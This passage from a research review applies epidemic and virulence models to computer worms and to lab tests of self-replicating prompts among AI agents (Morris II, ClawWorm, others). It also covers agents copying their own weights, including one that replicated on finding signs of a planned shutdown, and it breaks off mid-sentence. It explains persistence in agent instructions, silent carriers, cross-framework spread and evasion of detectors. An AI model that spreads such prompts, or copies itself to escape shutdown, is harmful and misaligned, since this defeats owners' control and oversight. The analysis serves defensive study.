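|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Widespread within hours | Perhaps a tenth of internet hosts | Overloaded computers until they stalled | Administrators removed it within days |
| Code Red (2001) | Under 14 hours to its first peak | 359,000 machines | Defaced some web pages and attacked a White House website | Stopped on a preset date, returned in August, then declined as owners patched |
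| Slammer (2003) | 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | At least 75,000 machines | Clogged networks, with no deliberate damage | Persisted at a falling level for more than 13 years |
| Witty (2004) | Most vulnerable machines in 45 minutes | About 12,000 machines | Gradually destroyed data on the hard disk | Half the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours |
| Conficker (2008) | About two years to its peak | Millions of machines | Sold fake antivirus software, otherwise little | Its authors abandoned it, but nearly a million machines were still infected after six years |
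| Mirai (2016) | Tens of thousands of devices in a day | Hundreds of thousands of devices | Flooded other people's websites with traffic | Its authors published the code, and others released variants |
| WannaCry (2017) | Worldwide within a day | More than 200,000 machines | Encrypted files and demanded a ransom | A researcher triggered a built-in stop, but altered copies kept circulating |

The sizes are approximate because researchers usually count internet addresses, and one machine can use several. During two weeks in August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red coming from two million addresses, but never from more than about 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Estimates for Conficker vary even more. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports up to 15 million infected machines.

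### Did harm shorten a worm's life?

Witty is the clearest case of a worm that destroyed its hosts. It alternated between sending copies of itself and overwriting random parts of the hard disk, until the computer crashed or someone restarted it. An analysis quoted in eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* predicted at the time that the worm would die out along with the systems it infected. Shannon and Moore found that infected machines dropped out much faster than in earlier outbreaks. They thought this was mainly because of the destructive code, although filtering and cleanup also contributed.

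However, the damage came too late to limit Witty's reach, because nearly every vulnerable machine had caught the worm in the first 45 minutes. Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, a growth rate of about 1.1 per hour. By a rough calculation, losing half the infected machines every 12 hours, a loss rate of about 0.06 per hour, would have slowed its early growth by only about 5%. Destroying hosts this slowly determines how long a worm lasts after it runs out of new machines, but has little effect on how many it reaches.

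Even Witty's fast decline is weaker evidence than it looks. Witty infected only computers running certain security products, whose owners were probably more attentive than most. Blaster, a Windows worm from 2003 that did not damage data on the computers it infected, also lost about half its active machines every 12 hours for the first few days. Unlike Witty's, Blaster's decline then levelled off, and tens of thousands of networks still had infected machines a year later.

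Slammer is the main counterexample to the idea that very fast worms burn out. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. After about three minutes, those machines were sending 55 million probes a second, and the network had too little capacity for more. New copies then had to share bandwidth with existing ones, so each added less to the spread. Cash machines failed, airlines canceled flights, and an emergency call center near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals, even though Slammer contained no code for doing damage.

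Yet Slammer lasted much longer than Witty. Eight years later, Kaspersky's Securelist site still ranked it among the leading sources of attack traffic, before its traffic dropped suddenly on March 9, 2011. Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, found about 50 addresses a day still searching for machines to infect, down from 20,000 to 30,000 in 2003 and 2004. In APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), the network researcher John Kristoff reports monitoring about 300 systems for several weeks without receiving any copies. A network operator on the NANOG (2026) mailing list said that Slammer was still scanning, but gave no data, so Kristoff's observation is better evidence.

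Slammer probably lasted so long partly because most of its harm fell on the network. Many operators began blocking its traffic within an hour. Moore and colleagues point out in their Slammer study that this relieved the congestion but did not limit the infection, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Blocking also removed the symptom that might have led an owner to clean the machine, so a server behind a filter could stay infected without bothering anyone.

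Mirai was also fairly mild in its effect on its hosts, however much damage its attacks did elsewhere. It infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, and its operators used them to flood other people's websites with traffic. An infected camera still worked, so its owner had little reason to investigate. By Ullrich's comparison, Mirai's activity in late 2016 was about ten times Slammer's level in 2003 and 2004, which would be 200,000 to 300,000 addresses a day.

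Conficker fits the prediction that quiet replicators last. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already patched, but a third of machines still lacked the patch months later. Most owners would have noticed little except in April 2009, when the worm's creators used it to sell fake antivirus programs to close to a million people. By then an industry group had cut the creators off from most of the infected machines, and they eventually gave up on the worm. It kept spreading without them until around the end of 2010.

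Asghari and colleagues found that after that peak, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. National cleanup programs made no visible difference. Some internet providers may have considered Conficker too harmless to contact customers about, since nobody controlled it any longer. Infections that seem harmless should persist like this when removal depends on symptoms. The infected machines were still poorly secured, though. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker logs over the same six weeks.

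Being harmless did not help a worm that spread badly. The first version of Code Red did little damage and infected few machines. WannaCry did severe damage and spread around the world in a day, because it reached new machines before anyone could respond. Its later history is closer to that of myxoma. In 2019 the security company Sophos reported that the copies still in circulation ignored the original kill switch, and that most of them could no longer encrypt files. These copies could spread for years because they no longer gave owners an obvious reason to remove them. Someone may have disabled the kill switch on purpose, but the encryption probably broke by accident, since a broken ransom program is of no use to a criminal.

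### Worms that removed their rivals

Some worm authors designed their programs to remove rivals competing for the same hosts. Mirai shut down other malicious programs on the devices it infected and closed the route it had used to enter. In 2004 the e-mail worm Netsky deleted the rival worms Bagle and MyDoom, and the programmers behind Netsky and Bagle traded insults in their code.

Welchia, released a week after Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install the Windows patch that would keep it out. Its author may have meant well, but the traffic from its search for new machines disrupted many networks. Another worm could now remove Blaster from a machine, regardless of how much harm Blaster did there.

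A replicator that can exclude its rivals, as dormant phage lambda does, gains less by using up its host quickly. If the same is true of worms, competition between them need not make them more harmful, and may instead favor those best at taking over a machine and keeping it. The examples are only suggestive, because in every case an author decided to add the feature.

Worms can also compete without attacking each other. CodeRedII, an unrelated program despite its name, appeared in August 2001 and exploited the same flaw as Code Red. Moore and colleagues saw no increase in the total number of machines probing their network. They had expected this because both worms depended on the same unpatched servers. When an owner patched a server, both worms lost a potential host.

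### Why most viruses hardly spread

The famous outbreaks are a poor sample of self-copying programs. In the early 1990s Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, researchers at IBM, studied virus incidents in a large, stable group of personal computers. (A computer virus, unlike a worm, attaches itself to files or disks and usually needs a person to pass them on.) Only a small fraction of the known viruses had turned up in real incidents. One reason was that many had an R0 below 1, the epidemic threshold.

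Kephart and White also found that the successful viruses spread more slowly than simple epidemic models predicted. They attributed this to how people shared software, since someone who swaps disks with only a few colleagues soon has nobody left to infect. In well-protected companies, checking the neighbors of an infected machine also kept outbreaks small, as contact tracing does for human diseases.

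Later work complicated the idea of a threshold. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, cites papers by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani and by May and Lloyd, which found that the threshold almost disappears in networks where a few members have a huge number of connections. Let k be the number of connections a machine has, and let λ (lambda) be the rate at which an infection crosses one connection, divided by the rate at which infected machines recover. In the standard model, an infection can persist if

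λ > ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

The angle brackets mean an average over all machines. If every machine has 10 connections, ⟨k⟩ is 10, ⟨k²⟩ is 100, and λ must be above 0.1. If instead 99% of machines have 5 connections and 1% have 505, the average is still 10, but ⟨k²⟩ rises to 2,575 and the threshold drops to about 0.004. A replicator 25 times less infectious could survive in the second network, because the hubs are easy to infect and can infect many others.

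In an idealized network that keeps growing and has ever larger hubs, the threshold falls to zero. Real networks are finite, so their threshold is small but not zero, and a replicator just above it infects only a small share of machines. The same formula shows why defenders should protect the hubs first. If the 1% of highly connected machines in the example become immune, the threshold for the rest rises to at least 0.2, about 50 times its previous value.

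Smith uses this result to help explain the worm epidemics of the early 2000s, but it does not fit the best-known ones well. Code Red and Slammer tried addresses at random, so they did not need to follow existing connections. The result is more relevant to worms that spread through e-mail address books and to prompts that spread through an agent's contacts. The result also depends on the assumption that a machine with 100 times as many connections makes 100 times as many risky contacts. An agent that can send only a fixed number of messages a day would be a much less dangerous hub than the model implies.

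### Who did the selecting?

Worms changed a great deal between 1988 and 2017, mostly through the work of programmers. Code Red shows how abruptly a designer can improve a replicator. Every copy of the first version tried the same list of addresses in the same order, so most of its attempts reached machines that were already infected or could not be infected. A week later someone released an otherwise identical version in which each copy tried a different list, and it infected 359,000 machines in a day. Because all copies of the first version were the same, selection had no variants to act on, and the improvement had to come from a programmer.

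Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami argue in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011) that this was true of malicious software in general. As far as they knew, people had designed all of the more than 700,000 new malicious programs that appeared in 2007 alone. Many programs automatically changed their appearance as they copied themselves, but every copy still behaved the same way, so a defense that recognized the behavior would catch them all.

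The underlying obstacle is that ordinary machine code is brittle. A processor carries out instructions exactly as written, and a random change usually makes the program crash. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that such code can tolerate only a fraction of a percent of changes, compared with several percent to tens of percent in languages designed for digital evolution. Of every thousand altered copies, five would still work if the share were 0.5%, and two hundred if it were 20%. Few of the working variants will be any better than the original, so selection has far less to act on at the lower share.

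Time is a smaller obstacle. Bacteria in a long-running experiment took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on a new substance, and Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that a computer virus could go through that many in weeks. But many generations don't help if nearly all changes are fatal.

The paper also describes some accidents that show the barrier is not absolute. Random damage to an unimportant part of a virus called CIH produced a copy that most scanners missed and that could still reproduce. An error in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are written in the simple programming language built into office software. Many of these variants kept working because Word skipped over the damaged parts. The changes arose by chance, and scanners then selected for the copies they failed to detect. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim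 that changes in appearance cannot affect a virus's reproductive success, since a virus that looks different can escape defenders who search for a known appearance.

The macro viruses also suggest that how easily a change breaks a replicator depends on what reads its code. A processor tolerates very few changes, Word tolerated more, and a language model tolerates the most, since it can usually follow an instruction that another model has reworded. The objection that random changes nearly always break a replicator therefore applies much more to compiled programs than to prompts. The main difficulty for prompts is keeping the same effect from one copy to the next.

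Sperl (2010), in *Taking the redpill*, tested whether evolution could start on an ordinary Windows computer. He wrote a small self-copying program in a special language designed to survive random changes better than normal machine code, and it did. But in the first long run, all surviving copies were identical after hundreds of generations, because a mutation had broken the part of the program that caused mutations. Copies with this fault no longer produced defective offspring, so they outnumbered the rest and evolution stopped.

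Selection in this case favored exact copying. To get a longer run, Sperl had to add a separate program that deleted some of the identical copies. After 400 to 600 more generations, by his estimate, the survivors differed from their ancestor in about 192 places on average. Many of these changes were in unused parts of the file, and Sperl thought natural selection had been weak. The experiment shows that a replicator able to change its own rate of variation may evolve to stop varying. But it was small and needed constant tidying by helper programs, so we cannot infer from it what would happen on the open internet.

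Smith compares the history of malicious software to succession in ecology, in which one community of species replaces another as conditions change. He counted 8,530 families and major variants that appeared between 1986 and 2013. Viruses on floppy disks dominated for the first decade. Macro viruses took over in the late 1990s, and worms became common soon afterwards. By the end of the period, trojans, which are malicious programs disguised as something useful, were the main source of new threats.

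Smith measures the diversity of each period as exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each type's share of the new programs. The result is 4 if all four types are equally common and 1 if only one is left. Diversity peaked between 2000 and 2002 and then declined. The largest outbreaks contributed to the decline by prompting software companies to close the openings that had made them possible. Microsoft changed Office so that macros no longer ran without the user's permission, and macro viruses stopped being a major threat within ten years of their arrival. Floppy-disk viruses could no longer spread once people stopped using floppy disks.

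Trojans, which don't copy themselves, made up 87% of the infections detected in 2013, compared with 4% for worms. They rely on people to distribute and install them. Smith thinks they lasted because they exploit many different habits and programs, so no single patch stops them all. For replicators in general, pressure from defenders won't necessarily produce better self-copiers, because attackers may switch to other methods, as they did here.

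Succession describes this history well, but it is not evidence of natural selection among copies. Smith found no new variant that people had not designed, and compares automatic changes in a worm's appearance to silent mutations, which alter a gene without altering what it does. Worms fall somewhere between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, because people produced nearly all the useful variation, but the environment determined which designs worked and nobody could control how the worms spread.

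Conficker comes closest to showing what happens when a worm's developers stop updating it. In its first five months, they released several versions, with changes that made it spread faster and made it harder to take over. After they abandoned it, the worm kept copying itself for years on millions of machines, while people steadily removed it. Asghari and colleagues describe a smooth decline in infections, with no sign of a new variant that reversed it.

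### Other explanations for the pattern

Worm authors learned from one another, which makes it hard to say why a trait became common. After Mirai's authors published its code, many people built on it, and their variants shared its features whether or not each feature helped. A biologist would treat these variants as relatives, not as separate evidence. The same caution applies to worms that reused an earlier author's methods, so even a long list of quiet, durable worms might contain only a few independent cases.

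Worm writers' motives also changed. Kristoff notes that worms that spread just for the sake of spreading have become much less common, and that there is now typically another motive, such as money. Someone who wants to rent out infected machines needs them to keep working. InternetNews' *Conficker* quoted an analyst in 2009 who argued that the worm's creators wanted to keep their network of machines healthy, so Conficker's mildness may have been a business decision. With ransomware, the same motive can lead to harm, since WannaCry's creators could make money only by doing damage that the owner would notice.

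Self-propagating malware can also survive for a long time because people maintain it. Sality, a network of infected computers active since at least 2003, still had more than 15,000 machines when US and European authorities disrupted it at the end of August 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). Its suspected Russian operators still controlled it at the time. Its 23-year survival is therefore evidence of how long a replicator can last with human upkeep, but much weaker evidence of how long one could last alone.

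Windows XP came with a firewall that was off by default until a 2004 update, and Kristoff recalls that the number of Windows computers open to remote attack fell dramatically once that update became standard. Conficker peaked higher in countries where more people used older versions of Windows. It declined even more slowly than Windows XP machines were replaced, which suggests that many infections ended only when someone bought a new computer. In the trade-off model, such replacements count toward m, the losses unrelated to virulence, because they would have ended a harmful worm's infections equally well.

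The record overrepresents worms that were easy to observe. Code Red and Slammer were easy to count because their copies kept probing random addresses, including ones that researchers were watching. Conficker has an unusually complete history because defenders controlled the servers it contacted. Researchers would probably not have published measurements of a worm that infected a few hundred machines and died out, or of one that spread quickly and then went silent. In their study of Slammer, Moore and colleagues wrote that if its copies had stopped scanning after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

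## Laboratory tests of self-replicating prompts

Since 2024, several teams have written self-replicating prompts and released them among AI agents on closed test systems, where they could inspect every copy. With most computer worms, researchers could only watch from outside after the spread had begun. The tests measure quantities used in the models of virulence, such as how often a contact leads to infection, how well a text survives copying by a language model, and whether it persists after a restart. They are weaker evidence of what selection would favor, because the teams chose the texts themselves.

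### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Morris II spread between e-mail assistants that look up old messages before drafting a new one. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested it in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) on an assistant they had programmed, using 50 real e-mails from one author's account and two models, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. For the worm to spread, the assistant had to select the infected message from the stored ones, and the model had to copy the prompt into its reply. The prompt also carried a *payload* (instructions that do something other than copy the worm), which collected personal data.

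When the assistant looked up more old messages, it was more likely to include the infected one, but the model became worse at copying the prompt. With Gemini the results were:

| Old messages looked up | Chance that the infected one was included | Prompt copied exactly and payload carried out | New infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 1 per 10–20 e-mails received |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 1 per 2–5 |
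| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About 1 per 10 |

The worm spread best when the number of messages was in the middle of the range. This resembles the intermediate optimum of the trade-off model, but selection among prompts could not change the number of messages, because the assistant's programmer sets it. Cohen and colleagues counted only identical copies. Slightly altered copies might also work, so the reported copying rates are a lower limit.

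For a revised version, Cohen and colleagues used e-mails from the energy company Enron and found that an infected assistant compromised a new one about once in every five e-mails it generated. Cohen (2025), in the conference version of *Here Comes the AI Worm*, reports that each infected assistant infected 20 others within one to three days, far above an R0 of 1. However, the e-mail network was simulated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such attacks, treats the work as proof of feasibility and notes that the worm depends on assistants that automatically store, look up and process incoming messages.

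Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, found that self-copying can make a prompt attack more or less successful, depending on the network. They set up teams of agents that worked on a task one after another, and compared a self-replicating prompt with one that could pass an instruction only one step further. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, the non-replicating prompt rarely got past the second agent. When every agent saw the whole conversation, self-copying raised the success rate with GPT-4o by only about 14% in most attacks. In data theft, which required several agents to cooperate, the non-replicating prompt did better in teams of more than three. Copying gave each agent an extra task that could fail, and the scaffold was already delivering the text to every agent.

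In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari let 10 to 50 agents talk in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The prompt reached all 10 agents in 4.7 turns on average and all 50 in about 10.7. Infecting five times as many agents took only 2.3 times as long, as expected when infections grow roughly exponentially at first.

The agents in this experiment recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a model assigned on a scale from 1 to 10. One version of the prompt influenced its own score and got a 10 from GPT-4o. Without that feature, the prompt averaged about 2, and the infection died out after three turns because ordinary memories displaced it. An agent's limited memory can therefore act as a selective pressure too, even when no defender removes the prompt.

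Lee and Tiwari also found that GPT-4o ignored the prompt more often than the older GPT-3.5 did, but made fewer copying errors when it complied. A more capable model may thus be harder to infect but copy prompts more accurately. Both models are now far behind the best available ones, so the exact rates have little bearing on agents in use today.

### Success per contact in ClawWorm

The 2026 studies used agent frameworks that people actually run. A framework is a ready-made scaffold that users connect to a model of their choice. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source framework with more than 40,000 active installations. The worm, which they later renamed AgentWorm, leads an agent to add the worm's text to its own standing instructions and to pass the text on to agents it meets.

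The team ran 1,800 trials, each with an infected agent and a clean one. They tested each combination of four models, three payloads and three routes of infection 50 times. The text arrived through a web page, a "skill" (a downloadable add-on) or directly in a message. A trial counted as a success if the clean agent stored the text, carried out the payload after a restart and passed the text on. By this standard, 64.5% of trials succeeded.

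| Model | Text stored | Payload ran | Text passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

These rates cover up to three attempts by the infected agent, each with as many as eight turns of conversation, so they are not rates per message. On the first attempt, the success rate was only 22% with Kimi-K2.5 and 54% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

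Retries also helped less than they would have if the attempts were independent. With GLM-5, 48% of first attempts succeeded. At that rate, three independent attempts would produce at least one success 1 − 0.52³ = 86% of the time, but the actual figure was 56%. Some combinations of route and payload evidently failed each time. A model of spread that treats every new message as an independent trial would overestimate how much a replicator gains from retrying.

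The route a prompt took mattered about as much as the model it targeted. Attempts succeeded 81% of the time through skills, 59% through direct messages and 54% through web pages. With GLM-5, most attempts through messages and web pages failed, but 90% of those through skills succeeded. A text that spreads poorly by one route could therefore spread well by another in the same population of agents.

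### Copying fidelity over several hops

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity by running 30 chains for each route, with each agent infecting the next for up to five hops. They restored each target to a clean state before its turn. The default model was MiniMax-M2.5, the easiest of the four models to infect, so the results are probably higher than they would be with the others.

| Route | Success per hop | Average chain length | Share completing five hops if the rate were constant |
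|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 96% | 4.8 hops | 82% |
| Web page | 86% | 4.1 hops | 47% |
| Direct message | 74% | 3.0 hops | 22% |

Skills and web pages carry the worm in a file, so no model has to rewrite it. Success averaged 0.91 per hop over these two routes. At that rate, about three chains in five would complete all five hops (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). In direct messages, each agent wrote the text anew. The researchers found that the wording became vaguer and less authoritative along the chain, and they attribute the shorter chains to this loss of meaning.

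The average chain lengths suggest that early hops succeeded more often than later ones. A constant 74% success rate would give an average of 2.2 hops, but the observed average was 3.0. Gradual loss of meaning through rewording would produce this pattern. But the web-page chains also lasted longer than a constant rate predicts (4.1 hops instead of 3.3), even though their text came from an unchanging file. Something other than rewording probably contributed, but with only 30 chains per route it is hard to say what.

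Chains of this kind can also make copying look less faithful than it would be in an outbreak. Each generation consisted of a single copy, so a copy that had lost part of its meaning had no better-preserved sibling to compete with. Biologists use the same design to let harmful mutations accumulate, because breeding from one random individual per generation nearly eliminates selection. If each host instead infected several others, the copies that kept their meaning would infect more agents and could keep the text working for longer. How much longer would depend on how often a faithful copy arises, which the chains don't show.

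A worm copies itself more faithfully when every copy refers to the same web page or skill, but whoever hosts that file can stop all the copies by deleting it. Text that agents rewrite in each message degrades faster, but defenders have to find its copies one by one.

### Restarts and silent carriers

In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted each infected agent five times. The text survived all five restarts in every trial, and the agent carried out the payload again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. Scheduled restarts remove text that exists only in a conversation, so for such text they count toward m, the removal unrelated to virulence. The agent reloaded this worm when it restarted, so restarts added nothing to m. The model predicts that selection favors less virulent strains when m is lower, provided that harm and transmission are linked.

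In ClawWorm, carrying out the payload and passing on the text were only loosely linked. In about 15% of its trials, Kimi-K2.5 refused to carry out the payload but still passed on the text. The researchers call such agents asymptomatic carriers. In a later test with all four models, the researchers blocked the commands that the payloads needed. The share of agents that carried out the payload fell from 71% to zero, but the share that passed on the text fell only from 76% to 70%. An owner who watched only for suspicious commands would have concluded that the defense had worked, even though the text was still spreading.

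These carriers are the best laboratory evidence so far that a prompt can spread without noticeably harming its host. If that is generally true, a prompt gains nothing by harming its host, and removing prompts based on their symptoms should favor mild variants. However, the researchers wrote the copying instruction and the payload as separate parts, so one could be expected to work without the other. The result does not rule out prompts in which the two are inseparable.

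Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that success does not depend on the payload, but their own figures make this doubtful. The payload that collected information about the host succeeded in 71% of trials, the one that used up computing resources in 64%, and the one that fetched further instructions in 59%. With 600 trials for each payload, the gap of 12 percentage points between the first and last is much too large to be chance. But a trial counted as a success only if the payload ran, so the gap could reflect how often agents carried out each payload rather than how well the text spread.

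### The projected R0

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle, an abstract round of contacts, and multiplied that number by the overall success rate:

R0 = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5

R0 = 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5

The overall rate leaves out silent carriers, but spread depends on the share of new hosts that passed the text on. For Kimi-K2.5, that share was 55%, which gives 2.75 new infections per cycle instead of 2.

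A bigger problem with the name is that R0 counts the infections a host causes over the whole time it stays infected, while the formula counts only those it causes in one cycle. No host ever recovers in this projection, so the worm eventually reaches every agent even with one contact per cycle, when the paper's "R0" is 0.645.

R0 is the number of new infections an agent causes per cycle multiplied by the average number of cycles before someone cleans it. For Kimi-K2.5 with five contacts per cycle, the per-cycle number is 2.75, so owners would have to clean an infected agent within about a third of a cycle on average (1/2.75 ≈ 0.36) to bring R0 below 1. With one contact per cycle, they would have about 1.8 cycles. The trials did not measure how fast owners would respond.

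A revised version of the projection includes cleaning. When cleaning was slow, 95% to 97% of agents were infected once the outbreak levelled off. With much more aggressive cleaning, the share was 37% to 58%, and the worm died out only when each agent had a single contact per cycle.

Both versions assume even mixing, meaning that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. The resulting figure could be too high or too low. Real agents mostly deal with the same few partners, and such clustering slowed the computer viruses of the early 1990s, but a few agents with very many contacts would speed up the spread. The success rates are more likely to be too high than too low. The researchers expect slower spread in practice because people may notice a strange request, other messages compete for an agent's attention, and some owners change the default settings.

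### Spread between different frameworks

A replicator that works in only one framework runs out of hosts sooner than one that works in many. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang studied this using three open-source frameworks, which they do not name because the developers were still fixing the flaws. Their program searched each framework's code for places where stored text could later return to the model's input, and found 11, 12 and 8 of them.

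Persistence worked in a similar way in all three frameworks. The agents woke up on a schedule and reread their stored tasks, so an infected text could act again without a new message from the attacker. The text spread along a chain of three hops in each framework, and along another three-hop chain that crossed from one framework to another without any adaptation. Zha and Wang report that the speed of spread depended mainly on how often the agents woke up. If an agent checks its tasks once an hour, the generation time can be as long as an hour, even though the text could travel in seconds.

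The models also obeyed the stored text more often when it re-entered their input in the position of a user's request, as it did in 26 of the 31 places, than when it re-entered as part of the system prompt. Zha and Wang rate obedience only as "high" in the first case and "lower" in the second, which is too imprecise to calculate how strongly selection would favor texts that end up in the user's position.

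In one framework, researchers also switched off the agents' permissions one at a time. An infected agent that could not send messages kept the text but could not spread it, while one that could not write files spread the text but did not keep it. Either restriction would lower R0, but neither guarantees a value below 1. For example, an agent that forgets the text at the end of a session may already have passed it to several others.

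Zha and Wang's chains show that crossing between frameworks is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because the paper reports only whether each test succeeded and gives no rate per hop. Their comparison of models is also limited. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both complied 100% of the time, but both are small models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

ClawWorm had more trouble moving to a new framework. The original version failed every time on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, partly because Hermes scans skills before installing them. After the researchers redesigned the worm, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. A designer made the change in one step, as with the second version of Code Red. The experiment does not show whether small random changes to the text could have achieved the same result.

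Coding assistants can also host self-replicating prompts. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a January 2026 review, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that used shared code repositories to persist and spread. Like a skill, a repository preserves the text exactly, and agents that run on different frameworks can share it.

### Detection by resemblance

A defender can look for self-replicating prompts without knowing their wording, because part of the model's input reappears in its output. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that compares the input with the output. It caught every test worm, including some with wordings it had not seen before, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. For an assistant that handles 200 e-mails a day, that would mean about three false alarms daily.

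A detector like this catches close copies more easily than reworded ones, so among prompts that work equally well, selection would favor those that models reword more. But the direct-message chains in ClawWorm suggest that rewording also makes a prompt less effective. If both findings hold generally, closer copying would make a prompt more effective but easier to detect, and the amount of rewording that selection favors would depend on how many agents run such a detector.

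Nobody has measured the shape of that trade-off. Zha and Wang came closest, using an optimizer to find texts whose effect survives summarizing and paraphrasing. One model proposed candidates, a second rewrote them as an agent might, and a third judged the results. The chosen texts kept their effect better than ordinary ones, although their exact wording often changed. This shows that selection can reduce how much meaning prompts lose when they are rewritten. The experiment is a pure breeder scenario, because a judge picked the texts before any agent could pass them on. Zha and Wang did not test the texts against a detector based on resemblance.

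### One lineage at a time

All four studies compared variants in some way, but none let them compete for the same hosts.

| Study | Fixed by the researchers | Missing from the spread tests | Variants compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | Prompts, assistant program, mailboxes | Worm filters, cleaning of infected assistants | Different wordings, in separate runs |
| Prompt Infection | Prompts, order of agents in a team, first infected agent | Labels on messages from other agents, cleaning | With and without self-copying or memory scoring, in separate runs |
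| ClawWorm | Text templates, routes, payloads, limit on retries | Isolation of the agent's tools, human observers, cleaning | Routes and payloads, with a full reset after each trial |
| Zha and Wang | Starting texts, permissions, wake-up schedules | Controls on rereading stored text, cleaning | Candidate texts, compared by a model before release |

Some of the missing defenses are also rare in practice. OpenClaw can isolate an agent's tools so that the worm cannot store itself, which stopped ClawWorm completely. The researchers examined 50 backup files and active deployments that owners had published, and this isolation was enabled in none of them. The absence of cleaning is harder to justify as realistic, and it matters more for selection because being noticed never put a variant at a disadvantage.

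A successful trial shows that a text can infect a new host under the test conditions, but selection depends on whether one variant leaves more copies than another when both are present. Suppose the 71% and 59% success rates of two ClawWorm payloads did reflect how well each version spreads. In the projection without cleaning, either version would eventually infect the whole population if released alone, so they would look equally successful in separate tests. Now suppose both started together in equal numbers and each infected agent made five contacts per round. Copies of the better version would multiply by 1 + 5 × 0.71 = 4.55 per round and copies of the other by 1 + 5 × 0.59 = 3.95. The ratio of better to worse copies would therefore grow by about 15% per round, reaching about two to one after five rounds.

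Even that calculation holds only while clean agents are plentiful. Once they are scarce, the outcome depends on what happens when a text reaches an agent that already carries another one. The new text might replace the old one, the agent might pass on both, or conflicting instructions might stop it from passing on either. Mirai blocked rival malware from the devices it infected, but its author had deliberately added that feature. Every target in ClawWorm was clean at the start, so the trials cannot show whether one prompt would exclude another.

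In tests without owners, the more persistent version of a worm always looks better, but removal could also reverse that ranking. With Kimi-K2.5, retries raised ClawWorm's success rate from 22% to 40%, a factor of 1.8. If the additional messages led owners to clean infected agents twice as soon, a version that tried only once would have the higher R0.

Researchers also tend to publish the texts that worked. Knowing how many designs failed for each one that succeeded would help in estimating how rare working replicators are and how likely a small change is to produce a better one. Running more trials on a few successful lineages doesn't provide that information.

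Research on self-replicating prompts lacks a test like the lambda experiment, in which two marked strains of a virus competed for the same bacteria. A version with prompts would need two texts that researchers can still tell apart after agents reword them, a shared population of agents, and a known rate of removal.

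## Laboratory tests of agents that copy programs and model weights

In a second group of experiments, an agent installs a working model and its scaffold on another machine, whereas a self-replicating prompt spreads between agents that stay where they are. To complete a full cycle, the agent must find a target, gain the ability to run programs on it, get a model working on unfamiliar hardware, and start a copy that can repeat the process. In every study so far, the agent has performed some of these steps, while the others were simplified or done for it.

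Early tests measured the steps of self-replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on 86 tasks in areas such as obtaining resources, setting up copies on new computers and staying there for long periods. The models could do many of the steps, but the researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

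### Copying to a machine the agent can already enter

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether agents could copy themselves to a device they already had access to, without having to break in. They put 32 models into the same scaffold and told each one to replicate itself, without saying how. The agent had to log in, transfer its program and the model's weights, install missing software and start everything up. A trial counted as a success if the copied model and scaffold were running on the device and answered requests, even if the copy never made another copy.

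Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest successful models had 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Success rose from 10% at that size to 70% for a model with 123 billion parameters. A model with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so a few of the other 21 systems may also have had the ability. All the models dated from January 2025 or earlier, so current agents can do at least this well.

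An earlier Fudan study reported success rates of 50% and 90% for two models with about 70 billion parameters each. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of that study, found gaps in its statistics and suggested controlled experiments on models of varying ability. The 32-model study is close to such an experiment.

Pan and colleagues also tried harder versions of the task. In one, the target lacked software, disk space or normal network access. In another, an agent that nobody had told to replicate came across signs, while working on something unrelated, that people planned to shut it down. They report successful runs in both. A successful run shows that a model can do something, but doesn't show how often it would do it unprompted.

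### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, added the break-in. Its agents had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, then install a model on the compromised machine together with a copy of their scaffold and prompt. Success rates varied widely:

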